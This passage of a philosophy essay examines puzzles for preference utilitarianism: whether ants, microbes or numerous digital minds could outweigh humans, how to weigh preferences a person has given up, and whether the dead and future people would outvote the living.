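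Another criticism is that nematodes may fall below a threshold for having any welfare. A commenter on Grilo's post thought that a single neuron clearly can't feel anything, and doubted that about 300 can either. Grilo replied that nobody knows where such a threshold would be, and gave nematodes at least a 10 percent chance of being sentient. He quoted the philosopher Kristin Andrews, who notes that the nematode *C. elegans* can learn by association, and that morphine changes how quickly it reacts to heat. This is some evidence of sentience, although a simple reflex circuit might behave the same way.

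Fischer objects that his models were never meant for animals like these. He thinks it is normal to build a model for one purpose and distrust it for others, and he would not use this one where the probability of sentience is extremely low, though he admits he has no exact cut-off. Grilo (2025), in *Debate*, argues that organisations using the estimates for farmed animals should also consider soil animals, or at least explain why they don't. This is a fair challenge, because the reason for taking shrimp seriously was that small weights can add up.

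### Does doubt about sentience help?

We could give ants less weight because they may not be sentient. If there is a 1 percent chance that they are, their expected weight is a hundredth of what it would be if we were certain. Ants would then outweigh us in expectation if a sentient ant counted for more than about 1/24,000 of a person. That threshold is still very low, and Rethink Priorities sees no good argument for putting the probability of sentience below 1 percent for the adult invertebrates it studied.

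Discounting in this way also gives weight to creatures that almost nobody believes are sentient. Sebo calls this problem "Pascal's bugging", after Eliezer Yudkowsky's puzzle "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger asks for $10 and promises to bring back $20 tomorrow. You don't believe him, so he promises more and more. If the promised sum grows faster than your doubts, standard decision theory eventually implies that you should hand over the money. Microbes can create the same problem through their numbers. Unless the probability that a microbe feels anything is exactly zero, enough microbes will outweigh us in expectation, however little each would feel.

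Grilo has done this calculation for bacteria. He assumes that there are 10³⁰ of them, each with a 0.46 percent chance of being sentient, and extends two of Rethink Priorities' models to estimate their welfare range. The most that bacteria could gain in a year then comes out at nearly five million billion times the most that humans could gain. (Fischer's objection applies here too, and Grilo himself thinks the true welfare ranges are much lower.)

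We can avoid this by ignoring very small probabilities, which Sebo mentions as a possible change to decision theory. But doing so helps much more with bacteria than with insects. Most of us take a 1 percent chance of a disaster seriously, for example when we buy insurance, so a cut-off high enough to exclude ants would also exclude many risks we think we should guard against.

### Weighting species, or status

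We could instead give each species the same total weight and divide it equally among its members. There are millions of animal species, including thousands of ant species, so humanity would get one share among millions. If we treated all ants as a single species, 20 quadrillion of them would count for as much as 8.2 billion people. Each member of a species with 100 survivors would count for as much as 82 million people. Our species would also have the same weight whether there were 100 of us or ten billion. If a smaller population left everybody's preferences slightly better satisfied, letting our numbers fall almost to nothing would increase the sum.

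A compromise is to divide each individual's weight by the square root of its species' population. Ants would still outweigh us by about 1,600 to 1, even if we treated them as one species. We could choose a formula that put us ahead, but then we would be choosing the weights to get the result we wanted.

Shelly Kagan argues that moral status comes in degrees. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) explains that, on his view, the same amount of suffering matters more in a being of higher status, and status depends on the being's psychological abilities and potential. An ant would then count for less both because it feels less and because what it feels matters less. But suppose an ant has a welfare range of 0.002, like a silkworm's, and a status of 0.002. Multiplying the two gives each ant four millionths of a human's weight, and ants together still outweigh humans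 by about 10 to 1.

Rethink Priorities finds graded moral status very hard to defend, and notes that reviewers found deep problems in the most systematic defence of it. Graded status is also incompatible with Singer's principle of equal consideration. And humans might not have the highest status, since a being with greater psychological abilities could rank above us.

We can guarantee that ants never outweigh us by giving no weight to animals below a certain level of complexity. If the threshold were 10⁹ synapses, for example, mammals and birds would count but almost no insects would. A more drastic proposal is to count animals only so far as humans care about them, which in Dworkin's terms means counting our external preferences and ignoring the animals' own preferences. Kittens would then do better than rats, and we might ban cockfighting while killing chickens by the billion for food,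 which is roughly how we behave now. But both proposals give up the idea that every sentient being counts.

### When do their interests conflict with ours?

We add up preferences to compare acts, and only the preferences that an act affects make a difference to the comparison. So ants can outweigh us in total without outweighing us in every decision that involves them. If a town is deciding how late to keep its library open, the number of ants in the world is irrelevant, because no ant will be better or worse off.

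Suppose a family of four wants to build a house on a plot where 40,000 ants live, and each being's stake is proportional to its weight. If an ant has a weight of one millionth, the world's ants together outweigh all humans by 2.4 to 1, but the family still wins this dispute by 4 to 0.04. If an ant's weight is 0.002, the ants on the plot win by 80 to 4. For a given weight, the result depends on how many ants an act affects for each person it affects. The global ratio of 2.4 million ants per person applies only to a choice between the interests of all the world's ants and those of all its people.

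Such a choice is hard to imagine, partly because ants, unlike Tocqueville's majority, do not all want the same thing. Neighbouring colonies fight over food and territory, so an act that helps one will often harm another.

Insects also presumably want fewer kinds of things than we do. An ant may want to eat and avoid injury, but it has no preferences about elections, marriage or what to read. This limits the number of conflicts but barely changes the totals. Even if each person had a thousand preferences for every one that an ant had, all equally strong, ants' preferences would outweigh ours by 2,400 to 1. And if we rescaled each being's preferences from 0 to 100, as in Tomasik's cookie example, having few preferences would not reduce an ant's weight.

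Some ordinary human activities affect vast numbers of insects. Sebo's example is climate change. Warmer climates tend to favour smaller animals, so the world might end up with more small animals and fewer large ones. If small animals have more welfare at stake in total than we do, then whether climate change is good or bad over that period depends mainly on how it affects them, even though people will suffer and die because of it. The insects' interests would outweigh ours even though the insects, like the football viewers in Jones's case, wish nobody harm.

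People and insects also compete less directly, because money we spend on people could go to insects instead. What the money can achieve matters more here than the size of the populations. Grilo says that we should look for the greatest improvement per dollar, so the animals with most of the world's welfare need not be the ones to help first. We know how to prevent malaria in a child, but we hardly know how to improve an ant's life. For now this is probably the best practical reason for a preference utilitarian to spend money on people, though it would weaken if we learned more about ants.

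### Utility monsters and digital minds

A single being could tyrannize everyone else, just as a majority could. In 1974 Nozick imagined a utility monster that would gain more from our sacrifice than we would lose, and objected that utilitarians would apparently have to sacrifice us all to it. Weighting preferences by strength protects a minority with intense preferences, but it also means that one being that cares more than 8.2 billion times as strongly as the average person outweighs everyone on Earth. In that case, giving everybody a vote would protect us better than adding up preferences.

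Parfit replied that we can hardly imagine a life millions of times as worth living as the best human life. But he thought that large numbers of beings could produce similar results, and those are easy to imagine. Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds could be both numerous and able to benefit enormously, assuming that a suitably designed computer system could be conscious. They call a being that is much better than humans at turning resources into well-being a "super-beneficiary". Ants may already meet that definition.

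Numbers are the easiest part, because anyone with the hardware can copy a program in moments. Digital minds may also be cheap to keep. In one of Shulman and Bostrom's examples, the energy that supports one person for a month supports ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. If each of them also had preferences ten times as strong as ours, the same energy would do 1,200 times as much good. They might think thousands of times faster than we do as well, and so fit many years of experience into one, though this would take more hardware. (Designers could also give them preferences that are very easy to satisfy, which raises separate questions about created preferences.)

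Shulman and Bostrom think preference strength is a more doubtful route, because it depends on comparing strengths between beings. Giving every being an equal say would avoid the comparison and stop any one being from dominating through immensely strong preferences. But a very simple mind, perhaps no more complex than a thermostat, would then have as much influence as a person, and anyone who wanted more influence could make a great many such minds.

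They also have a general argument for expecting something to outweigh us. Larger minds take more resources to build and run, and presumably have more welfare. If welfare grows more slowly than resource use, we would get the most welfare by making huge numbers of tiny minds, and if it grows faster, by making a few gigantic ones. It would be quite a coincidence if the most efficient size were that of a human mind. This seems right, but it shows only that we are unlikely to be the best use of resources, not that we are much worse than the best.

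Digital minds would conflict with us much more often than ants do, because they might vote, own property and need electricity. Shulman and Bostrom consider an equal basic income for everyone. If digital minds multiply quickly, the payment has to shrink, perhaps to an amount that keeps a program running but lets a person starve. Digital minds could also become the majority of voters within a few years. One remedy is to require any mind that copies itself to share its vote with the copies. We would probably want the same rule if people could copy themselves, so it need not discriminate against machines. But the rule is harder to justify when we add up preferences, since each copy would have its own.

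### Accepting the result

Sebo thinks utilitarians should accept in theory that insects can matter more than we do, and that microbes or AI systems can matter more than insects. He says that every moral theory has some consequences that are hard to believe, and that our intuitions are poor evidence here because we have an interest in the answer and find it hard to grasp large numbers. He adds that any theory with a duty to help others, or not to harm them, will have to compare small groups of large animals with large groups of small ones. That is true, but a theory that limits aggregation, unlike preference utilitarianism, could rule out many tiny claims outweighing a human life.

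Sebo expects that, in practice, we will usually be right to put humans first for some time. Helping insects is difficult, and what happens to humanity will probably determine how many beings live in the distant future and how well they live. Utilitarians therefore have a reason to protect us, but mainly because we are useful. Sebo accepts that utilitarians might later have to use much of our resources to create vast numbers of happy artificial minds, and that this may be just as hard to believe as the conclusion it lets them avoid.

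Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise for a future with super-beneficiaries. If these beings receive 99.99 percent of all resources and humans receive 0.01 percent, the total is about 99.99 percent as high as it could be. Humans might also be at least 90 percent as happy with this as with having everything, because the world would be much richer. People who are unsure which moral theory is right, or want to avoid a fight, have good reason to agree to it. But a preference utilitarian who was sure of the theory and no longer needed human cooperation would have to give the super-beneficiaries the last 0.01 percent as well.

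## Does a preference someone has given up still count?

Rønnow-Rasmussen imagines that Tom has inherited his parents' house and doesn't mind whether he sells it. His sister once strongly opposed selling their childhood home, but she recently changed her mind and now mildly favours a sale. Suppose her old preference had strength 8, her new one has strength 5, and nobody else cares. If only her present preference counts, Tom should sell, by 5 to 0. If the old one counts in full, he should keep the house, by 8 to 5, although neither of them now wants him to.

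Her old opposition is a given-up preference, a preference about the present or future that a living person once had but no longer has. If we multiply its strength by a weight *w*, keeping the house scores 8*w* and selling it scores 5, so the two options tie when *w* is 5/8. A preference utilitarian has to say whether *w* is above or below 5/8, and why.

Rønnow-Rasmussen considers three positions, on which we always, never or sometimes treat given-up preferences on a par with present ones. Treating two preferences on a par means letting only their strengths decide between them. He asks whether satisfying the old preference of Tom's sister is good in itself, so he sets aside any special obligation Tom has to her and any benefit to society from a custom of respecting old wishes.

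### Can we satisfy a preference that nobody has any more?

The simplest argument that a preference someone has given up never counts is that nobody can satisfy a preference that no longer exists. Rønnow-Rasmussen answers that, on Brandt's definition, satisfying a preference requires only that the desired event occur. The sister wanted the house to stay in the family, and if Tom keeps it, that happens even if she no longer wants it to.

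Someone could object that satisfaction is a relation between a preference and its object, so both must exist at the same time. Rønnow-Rasmussen replies that this would make some preferences that people plainly have pointless. A man may want to give money to Oxfam in a few years, even if by then he has become too selfish to want to, and we understand what it would be for that wish to come true.

Rabinowicz had suggested a different argument that a preference someone has given up never counts. If a utilitarian's concern for other people is an extension of each person's concern for himself, and we care only about our own futures, perhaps we should care only about other people's futures too. But a fact about our psychology probably can't settle what matters. Rabinowicz also admitted that it is hard to say why we shouldn't put ourselves in the place of somebody in the past. Tom, for example, can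 imagine being his sister ten years ago as easily as being her today.

So supporters of "never" need to claim that we can satisfy a given-up preference but that there is no value in doing so. Brandt's best-known example makes this claim attractive. A six-year-old boy decides he wants to celebrate his fiftieth birthday by riding a roller coaster. If he has long since lost interest by then, hardly anyone would think his friends have a reason to put him on one.

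Heathwood reports in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* (2006) that Brandt eventually gave up the view that our welfare consists in getting what we want, because he saw no satisfactory way for it to handle changing desires. In Heathwood's own example, a man has wanted all his life to have rock and roll at his fiftieth birthday party, but a week beforehand he starts to want easy listening instead. If every desire counts, we seem to do him more good by playing the rock and roll.

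Asking what the man would want if he knew all the facts, as Harsanyi does, would not help, because a fully informed person's tastes can change too. We also cannot look only at what he wants now. In another of Heathwood's cases, someone wants pushpin (a trivial game) today, but after that will want poetry for the rest of his life. Giving him pushpin permanently would not be good for him.

Heathwood thinks a desire-based theory can handle both cases by counting a satisfaction only when the person gets something while wanting it. On this theory, the man should have easy listening at his party and poetry in his old age, and Tom should sell the house. This is a version of "never" that does not reduce all value to pleasure, since the sister would benefit from the sale even if she did not hear about it.

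The theory seems too strict, though, for people with long projects. Suppose a novelist falls into a permanent coma just before her masterpiece comes out. Her desire for publication ends before the book is published, so on this theory its publication does not benefit her, even though she worked for years to bring it about. Heathwood admits that it isn't entirely clear what his condition implies for desires about other times, and he prefers a different theory, on which welfare consists in believing that we are getting what we want. But on that theory a false belief would benefit us as much as a true one, which won't satisfy anyone who objects to friends secretly reading her diary.

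### Preferences with a condition built in

Many given-up preferences cause no trouble, because the people who had them wanted them satisfied only if they still held them. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) gives the example that he may want to swim when the moon rises, but only if he still feels like it then. He calls such a desire conditional on its own persistence, and says we can obviously ignore it once it has gone. Many desires for things we expect to enjoy are conditional in this way, since getting those things will not please us after we have stopped wanting them. The desires for the roller-coaster ride and the birthday music are probably examples.

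Other desires have no such condition. Parfit imagines a stranger on a train telling him about her ambitions and her fears of failing. By the end of the journey he strongly wants her to succeed. He knows he will never see her again and that the feeling will fade, but he wants her to succeed even if he has stopped caring by then.

Rønnow-Rasmussen points out that this distinction doesn't support the answer "sometimes". If the sister opposed the sale only on condition that she went on opposing it, there is no longer any preference for Tom to satisfy or frustrate, and so none to weigh. If she opposed the sale unconditionally, Parfit's distinction gives Tom no reason to ignore her old preference.

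Rønnow-Rasmussen also doubts that conditional desires are very common, because a desire that includes a condition about its own survival is complicated. And someone who seems to have dropped a desire may have kept it and acquired a stronger one. The sister, for example, may still be fond of the house but want the money more.

Parfit considers another reason for ignoring past desires, which is that their owner has changed her mind about what is worth wanting. Suppose the sister used to think that families have a duty to keep their homes and now thinks this is nonsense. Her old preference depended on a judgement she rejects, so it is plausible that she can disregard it. Parfit makes an exception for changes that are really corruptions. (He remarks that many poets make worse and worse selections in successive editions of their *Selected Poems*.)

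But the same reasoning applies to future preferences. Parfit borrows a case from Thomas Nagel about a young man who values sex, spontaneity and frequent risks, and who expects that in twenty years he will value security, status and wealth. If he can ignore his past values because he now thinks them worthless, he can ignore his future values for the same reason. Preference utilitarians do not want to say that, because they count people's future preferences. They also count other people's preferences without first asking whether the values behind them are sound, so it is hard to see why they should treat the sister's rejected values differently.

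Parfit gave an example from his own life to which neither excuse applies. Between the ages of 7 and 24 he wanted above all to be a poet, even if he later came to prefer another career. He then lost the desire without deciding that poetry was less worthwhile. If past desires count, he had a strong reason to write poems in middle age, when he had no wish to. He thought most of us would find that hard to believe, and it seems to me the most damaging case for the view that past preferences always count.

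Parfit was arguing against the theory that each of us should do whatever best fulfils our own desires over our whole lives. If supporters of that theory ignore past desires because they are past, they can no longer claim that it never matters when someone has a desire, and they need a new explanation of why future desires count as much as present ones. Preference utilitarians need the same explanation, perhaps more urgently, since they are already neutral about whose preference it is. They could answer that the sister's future self will have to live with Tom's decision and her past self will not. But this answer assumes that it matters whether someone lives through the result, which most preference utilitarians deny.

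### Counting them for less

Tom could compromise by giving his sister's old preference half weight. Keeping the house then scores 4 and selling it scores 5, so he sells. Rønnow-Rasmussen asks what could justify the discount. If the value lies in satisfying people's preferences, and keeping the house would completely satisfy the old one, a preference utilitarian has no obvious reason to halve its weight. Brandt wrote that in some cases we should not ignore past desires "altogether", but as far as Rønnow-Rasmussen can tell, he never explained how much less than full weight he would give them.

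Another compromise is to count past preferences only when they do not compete with present ones. If the sister no longer cared either way, her old opposition would settle the matter and Tom would keep the house, which seems reasonable. Rønnow-Rasmussen rejects this rule because he follows G. E. Moore in thinking that a thing's intrinsic value depends on its own nature, so a competing preference can't remove it. Even for someone who doesn't share Moore's view, it is a problem that the rule would let a present preference of strength 0.01 override a past one of strength 8, or of strength 8,000.

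Rønnow-Rasmussen's most promising suggestion is that satisfying different preferences realises different kinds of value, which we have to judge case by case. We could then count the sister's old wish about the house and ignore the boy's wish about the roller coaster. But a utilitarian needs a single kind of value to add up, so she can't use this solution.

Rønnow-Rasmussen objects that, under "always", the sister would feel frustrated now for the sake of a preference she no longer has. A defender of "always" can count that frustration separately. If the sister also wants, with strength 4, not to be disappointed, selling wins by 9 to 8 even with the old preference at full weight. But this helps only when the numbers are close. An old preference of strength 10 would still outweigh her present ones.

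If the sister lives abroad and will never find out what happened to the house, nothing Tom does with it will disappoint her. Rønnow-Rasmussen finds the answer less clear when a past preference conflicts with a present one that is not about the person's own experiences. So some of our reluctance to let the past preference win may come from picturing her disappointment rather than from any general view about when preferences stop counting.

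### A table of changing attitudes

The sister's two preferences concern the same decision. People also change their minds about whole periods of their lives. *Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across Time* (Bykvist, 2022) sets out such changes in a table. Each row shows a person's attitudes at one time, and each column shows the period those attitudes are about. The numbers are positive if the person favours the period and negative if she disfavours it. In the first example, a person prefers her adventurous youth while she is young and her quiet old age once she is old.

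| | Towards youth | Towards old age |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude in youth | 4 | 1 |
| Attitude in old age | 1 | 2 |

Bykvist asks which period is better for her, and wants an answer that doesn't change as she gets older. He proposes a constraint he calls diagonalism. A period is good for you if and only if you favour it during that period, and the more strongly you favour it then, the better it is for you. It is bad for you if you disfavour it at the time, and neutral if you are neutral. We therefore compare only the numbers on the diagonal from top left to bottom right. Here they are 4 and 2, so her youth was better for her.

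One reason to accept diagonalism is that it is odd to call a period good for someone who was indifferent to it at the time. Diagonalism also works for people who can't judge other parts of their lives. A small child has no view about being forty, and a very old man may have forgotten his childhood, but we can still compare how each felt about his life at the time. In *Prudence for changing selves*, Bykvist (2006) takes a similar view of choices that shape our later preferences, arguing that what counts is how you feel about a life when you are actually leading it.

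Diagonalism can conflict with what a person prefers at every time in her life. Suppose that when young she rates her youth at −2 and her old age at −4, and when old she rates them at 4 and 2. She always prefers her youth, but diagonalism implies that her old age is better for her, because she rates her youth at −2 during her youth and her old age at 2 during her old age. Bykvist accepts this. He also shows that the alternative can produce Condorcet's paradox within a single life, with the person's earlier and later selves as the voters. If one period is better than another whenever the person prefers it during both of them, period A can be better than B, B better than C, and C better than A.

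Diagonalism doesn't require Tom to ignore his sister's old preference, even though that preference lies off the diagonal. Diagonalism is only about how well someone is doing at a particular time, and Bykvist thinks that attitudes towards other times affect how well a life goes as a whole. His example is the novelist in a coma. He says that the publication of her book makes her life better without making any moment of it better. He leaves open how much weight such attitudes should have, but suggests that it may depend on how long the person held them, how they arose, how psychologically connected she is to her earlier self, and whether their objects have value of their own. So someone can accept diagonalism and still put the weight of the sister's old preference above or below 5/8.

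### The case against diagonalism

Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, uses Bykvist's table to argue against him. In her version of the example, the numbers are as follows.

| | Towards youth | Towards old age |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude in youth | 10 | −5 |
| Attitude in old age | −3 | 7 |

Moreno thinks Bykvist treats two questions as one. The first is how well off the person is during her youth. That depends on how fully the preferences she has then are satisfied, including those about later events, so we add along the row, which gives 5 for youth and 4 for old age. The second is how good her youth is for her, given everything she ever feels about it, so we add down the column, which gives 7 for youth and 2 for old age. The diagonal numbers, 10 and 7, don't measure either of these.

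She also tries to explain why diagonalism seems right. A young woman who loves grapes may know that she will dislike them when she is old. When she says that having grapes is good, she means that she would enjoy some now, and she doesn't care whether her older self gets any. In cases like this, the two selves are happy to let each other decide, so only the diagonal matters. But suppose she does want her older self not to own a certain ring. Then it is arbitrary to ignore that wish, merely because it is about a later time, when we ask how well off she is.

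This distinction is useful in Tom's case. The sister's objection applies to a sale today if she wanted the house never to leave the family, but not if she opposed the sale because it would have upset her back then.

Bykvist objects that adding along the rows can hide an obvious improvement. Suppose someone in her youth rates youth at −2 and old age at 2, and in old age rates them at −4 and 4. Both rows add up to zero, although she disliked her life when she was young and likes it now. Moreno replies that old age is still the better period for her, since the columns add up to −6 and 6. Moreno also thinks the young woman might truly say that the hope of a better future made her life worth living. But the young woman could have felt that hope just as strongly if the better future had never arrived. Her hope is a reason to count what she felt when she was young, which is different from counting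 the satisfaction of her preference decades later.

On Moreno's view, the rows and the columns always add up to the same total for the whole life (9 in her example). If we apply this to the sister and take every number at face value, her life goes better if Tom keeps the house. Moreno does not go that far. She says how we should account for attitudes from different periods probably depends on other things as well.

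### Forty years against one

So far we have counted the sister's old preference once, however long she had it. Suppose she opposed the sale for forty years with strength 8 and has favoured it for one year with strength 5. If we multiply strength by time, the old preference outweighs the new one by 320 to 5. If she favoured the sale for another thirty years, the old preference would still outweigh the new one, by 320 to 155. Giving past years less weight makes little difference, because the old preference outweighs the single recent year as long as each past year has more than 1/64 of the weight of a present one.

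Counting preferences a person has given up amounts to majority rule among their past and present selves. If each year counts as a separate self, forty past selves outvote the present one, even though only the present self has to live with the decision.

Parfit describes a similar case in which, for fifty years, his two strongest desires are that Venice survive and that he help save it. He makes regular payments to a fund for its preservation. Then he develops a new passion and stops caring about the city, with only a few years left to live. If a desire's strength and duration both count, the two desires he has lost may outweigh his present and future ones, and it would then be worse for him to stop paying. Parfit thinks this conclusion may embarrass those who count past desires.

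We might deny that duration matters, because keeping the house is a single event even if someone has wanted it for forty years. But if duration never matters, a five-minute desire counts as much as an equally strong one that lasts fifty years. Parfit finds it plausible that duration matters for strong desires and is unsure about weak ones.

Counting duration would also change the balance between different people. Suppose an old villager has spent sixty years wanting the church bells to ring every morning, and 59 newcomers have each wanted silence just as strongly for one year. If each year of wanting counts separately, his preference outweighs theirs combined by 60 to 59. A minority of long-standing residents would gain protection, but young people would lose it, and so would short-lived animals such as mice, which can't hold a preference for decades because they live only about two years.

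Rawls and Nozick would not object to this, because all the selves belong to the same woman. She seems to be like the patient at the dentist. But the patient enjoys his healthy teeth, and it is not clear that the sister's earlier selves get anything if Tom keeps the house.

### Benefits to past selves

One answer comes from the philosopher Dale Dorsey, who argued in 2013, as Bykvist reports, that satisfying a desire benefits you when you have the desire, even if what you want happens later. On this view, if Tom keeps the house, his sister was better off during those forty years than she would have been if he had sold it. Tom can bring this about without changing the past, because what he does this year can make it true that her wishes in 1990 were satisfied, just as it can make it true that a prediction from 1990 was correct.

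Dorsey later defended the idea that later events can benefit past selves, in a paper that Moreno cites for an argument similar to her own. If someone cares about what happens at a later time, it seems arbitrary to disregard her concern just because she no longer has it by then. Bykvist disagrees. He finds it natural that how well you are doing at a time should depend only on what is true of that time, though he does not rest his case on this.

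If Dorsey is right, the sister's past selves have interests that Tom can still serve and can't dismiss as pointless. But that would make her present self even easier to outvote, because there would be forty years' worth of real beneficiaries on the other side.

Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, offers a way to limit the power of past preferences. When he was deciding whether to adopt a child, he knew that becoming a parent might change his values. He concluded that he should treat himself as a collective of selves, each with its own values, rather than as one unified person. In his book on such choices, he recommends acting on a weighted average of what these selves value. He thinks the weights can be unequal, because someone who weighted all her selves equally might feel alienated from her own decisions. She might reasonably give more weight to selves who share her memories,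 beliefs and values, and to past selves whose sacrifices she now benefits from.

Giving older preferences less weight can keep them from prevailing just because someone held them for a long time. Suppose the sister's weight falls by two thirds with each year we go back, so that last year's self gets 1/3, the one before gets 1/9, and so on. The forty past selves then have a combined weight of just under 1/2. Their opposition scores just under 4, which is less than 5, so Tom should sell. The result would be the same if she had opposed the sale for four hundred years. But if the weight falls only by half each year, the past selves have a combined weight of just under 1, their opposition scores nearly 8, and he should keep the house, so the result depends on the choice of weights, as it did between species.

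Pettigrew's proposal is more convincing as advice to someone deciding about her own life than as a rule for adding up everybody's preferences. Pettigrew measures closeness from the self who is choosing. If Tom did that, he could also give more weight to people who resemble him, which no impartial theory allows. If he measured closeness from his sister's present self instead, he would be assuming that her present self has special authority over her other selves, which supporters of "always" deny.

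Weighting by closeness also means that the more someone has changed, the less their earlier preferences count. That seems right for the six-year-old and his roller coaster. It seems wrong for the man who wanted to give money to Oxfam even if he became selfish, because the more selfish he becomes, the less weight his earlier wish has against his new ones.

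## Would the dead and the unborn outvote the living?

According to the Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?*, about 117 billion people had been born by 2022, and 7.96 billion of them were alive. That leaves about 109 billion dead, or 13.7 for each living person. The ratio has been falling for a long time because the population has grown so fast.

| Year | Living (billions) | Dead (billions) | Dead per living person |
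|---|---|---|---|
| 1 CE | 0.30 | 54.7 | 182 |
| 1900 | 1.66 | 102.9 | 62 |
| 2022 | 7.96 | 109.1 | 13.7 |
| 2050 (projected) | 9.75 | 111.1 | 11.4 |

These numbers are rough. No demographic data exist for more than 99 percent of human history, so the Bureau starts with two people in 190,000 BCE and assumes steady growth within each period. *How many people have ever lived?* (2026) describes a failed attempt to reproduce the Bureau's method and notes that estimates of the world's population in 10,000 BCE range from 1 million to 20 million. But even if the dead numbered only a third of the Bureau's figure, they would outnumber the living by more than four to one.

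Future people may greatly outnumber both the living and the dead. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) gives three estimates of the expected number of future people, an average over possible futures weighted by probability. The lowest is 10¹⁴, or ten billion lives per century for a million years. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper gets the same figure from a 0.1 percent chance that humanity lasts a billion years. The other estimates, 10¹⁸ and 10²⁴, allow for people settling other planets and for conscious computer programs. *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney) gives 10¹⁶ as a typical lower-end estimate. Even at 10¹⁴, there would be about 12,500 future people for each living person and about 900 for each dead one.

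The higher estimates depend on unlikely futures. Suppose there will most likely be ten billion people per century for a million years, but there is a 1 percent chance of a trillion per century for 100 million years. That chance makes the expected total about a hundred times larger. So the unborn can be a huge majority in expectation even if their actual number will probably be far smaller than the expected one.

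### Satisfying a wish after death

The number of dead people matters only if we can still satisfy or frustrate their preferences. *Posthumous Harm and Changing Desires* (Asker 2024) discusses David Boonin's example of Alice, who wants her ashes scattered at the top of her favourite mountain. After she dies, her husband flushes them down the toilet. On the usual definition, he has frustrated her preference because what she wanted does not happen, even though she will never know.

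It seems odd to say that death must make a difference here. In *Duties to the Dead*, Stemplowska imagines that somebody steals the manuscript of her novel from the publisher. Returning it would remove an obstacle to her becoming a published novelist, whether or not she was still alive. Some wishes can be fulfilled only after the person dies. Chopin wanted his heart buried in Warsaw, and his sister smuggled it there.

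Critics ask who could be worse off when Alice's husband flushes the ashes, since Alice no longer exists. *How to conceive the dignity of the dead?* describes Joel Feinberg and George Pitcher's answer as the common one. They distinguish the dead person as she is now from the person she was when alive, and say that the interests harmed are those of Alice as she was when alive. Her husband can harm those interests without changing the past, just as Tom could frustrate his sister's old wishes about the house without changing the past.

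Asker defends a distinction that lets us give no weight to given-up preferences without also ignoring Alice, who no longer cares about her ashes. The sister changed her mind about the house, whereas Alice stopped having a preference only because she died. The distinction also helps make sense of a dispute about Parfit, who held that we have no reason to fulfil desires we no longer care about. Some readers thought this committed him to ignoring preferences like Alice's. Luper (2005), in *Past desires and the dead*, replies that the argument is subtly equivocal and does not commit Parfit to indifference about what happens after we die.

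Asker supports the distinction with the case of Andy, who wants Maya Angelou's poem "Still I Rise" read at his eightieth birthday. After careful thought, he chooses "On Aging" instead. He then has a stroke that leaves him unable to have any opinion about poetry. Although he now wants neither poem, his family has more reason to read "On Aging". The best explanation seems to be that he abandoned his wish for "Still I Rise" but only lost his wish for "On Aging".

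If this is right, Tom's decision depends on when his sister dies. He should sell the house because she lived long enough to favour a sale, but if she had died before changing her mind, her opposition would still count with strength 8 and he should keep it. Douglas Portmore objects that such results can be arbitrary. Someone might keep switching between two poems for his funeral and happen to die while preferring the second. Asker replies that we can disregard unstable wishes. That is sensible, but a utilitarian who weighs preferences only by strength would need a further reason to do it.

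So preference utilitarians can use the distinction to disregard a living person's past preferences, but not the preferences of the 109 billion dead, because the dead can't change their minds.

### The empty world

Rønnow-Rasmussen imagines a choice between two worlds, only one of which will go on existing. The first contains beings who have the pleasant experiences they want. In the second, everybody has died, but everything they wanted to exist after their deaths exists. Suppose the first world has 8 billion inhabitants, each with preferences of total strength 10, and the second has 109 billion dead, each with preferences of total strength 1. If we count every preference, we should keep the second world, because its preferences add up to 109 billion and those in the first add up to only 80 billion. Rønnow-Rasmussen finds this counterintuitive, as most people presumably would.

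A defender could say that the dead are unlikely to have wanted this. People who build cathedrals generally hope somebody will visit them, and parents want their descendants to live. That makes the case unrealistic, but it doesn't explain why the empty world would be the wrong choice if the dead had wanted only the buildings.

The large numbers can't be the whole problem here, so the example does more than repeat the case of Jones and the football viewers. Suppose there is one contented living person, with preferences of strength 10, and one dead man who wanted his statue to stand forever, with a preference of strength 11. Keeping the statue and losing the person still seems wrong.

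Suppose the man with the statue is alive on a distant planet and will never hear what happened to it. Sacrificing the contented person for his sake seems hardly any better. If so, the problem is giving so much weight to satisfaction nobody feels, and it would remain even if we found a reason to exclude the dead.

### What do we owe the past?

In *What we owe the past*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Chen (2022) tried to make readers sympathise with the dead by imagining a conservationist who leaves a trust fund to save the rainforests. In 2100 his grandchildren read his will and laugh. They care only about cuteness, so they have filled the Earth with puppies, pandas and a few other species, and they spend his money on exterminating nearly all the rest. Chen thinks we have obligations to people like the conservationist, and suggests easy ways to meet them, such as upholding wills,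 visiting graves and supporting the children of the dead.

The example works partly because most readers like rainforests. If the grandfather had left his money to keep a golf club whites-only, we would be glad to see his grandchildren ignore his wishes. A commenter on *What We Owe the Past* points out that many of our ancestors would have hated our respect for black people and our tolerance of homosexuality. The commenter also hopes our descendants will betray many of us by banning factory farms.

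Counting the dead could therefore recreate a tyrannical majority after the living have stopped wishing anyone harm. Suppose the 49 members of a minority each want, with strength 10, to be left unharmed. The 510 people who used to wish them harm have been replaced by tolerant grandchildren, but 5,000 of their ancestors died with the same hostile preference, at strength 1. The ancestors' preferences outweigh the minority's by 5,000 to 490, although nobody alive wants the minority harmed. Excluding hostile preferences would solve this, but it raises all the difficulties that Harsanyi and Dworkin faced, and nobody can ask the ancestors whether they were ashamed of their hatred.

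Many people would rather leave the dead out. The commenter who mentioned our ancestors' prejudices says that the conservationist will feel nothing when his grandchildren laugh, and asks why we should care. Epicurus similarly held that death is nothing to us because it ends all sensation. His view assumes that nobody suffers a harm without experiencing it, which *Contextual Exceptionalism After Death* calls the experience requirement.

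Another commenter, who finds preference utilitarianism very implausible, correctly answers that under this theory a preference can be satisfied without anybody feeling satisfied. Someone who accepts the experience requirement must therefore give up most of what distinguishes preference utilitarianism from the older kind. And the requirement excludes only the dead, because future people will have experiences.

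### Mistaken and outdated wishes

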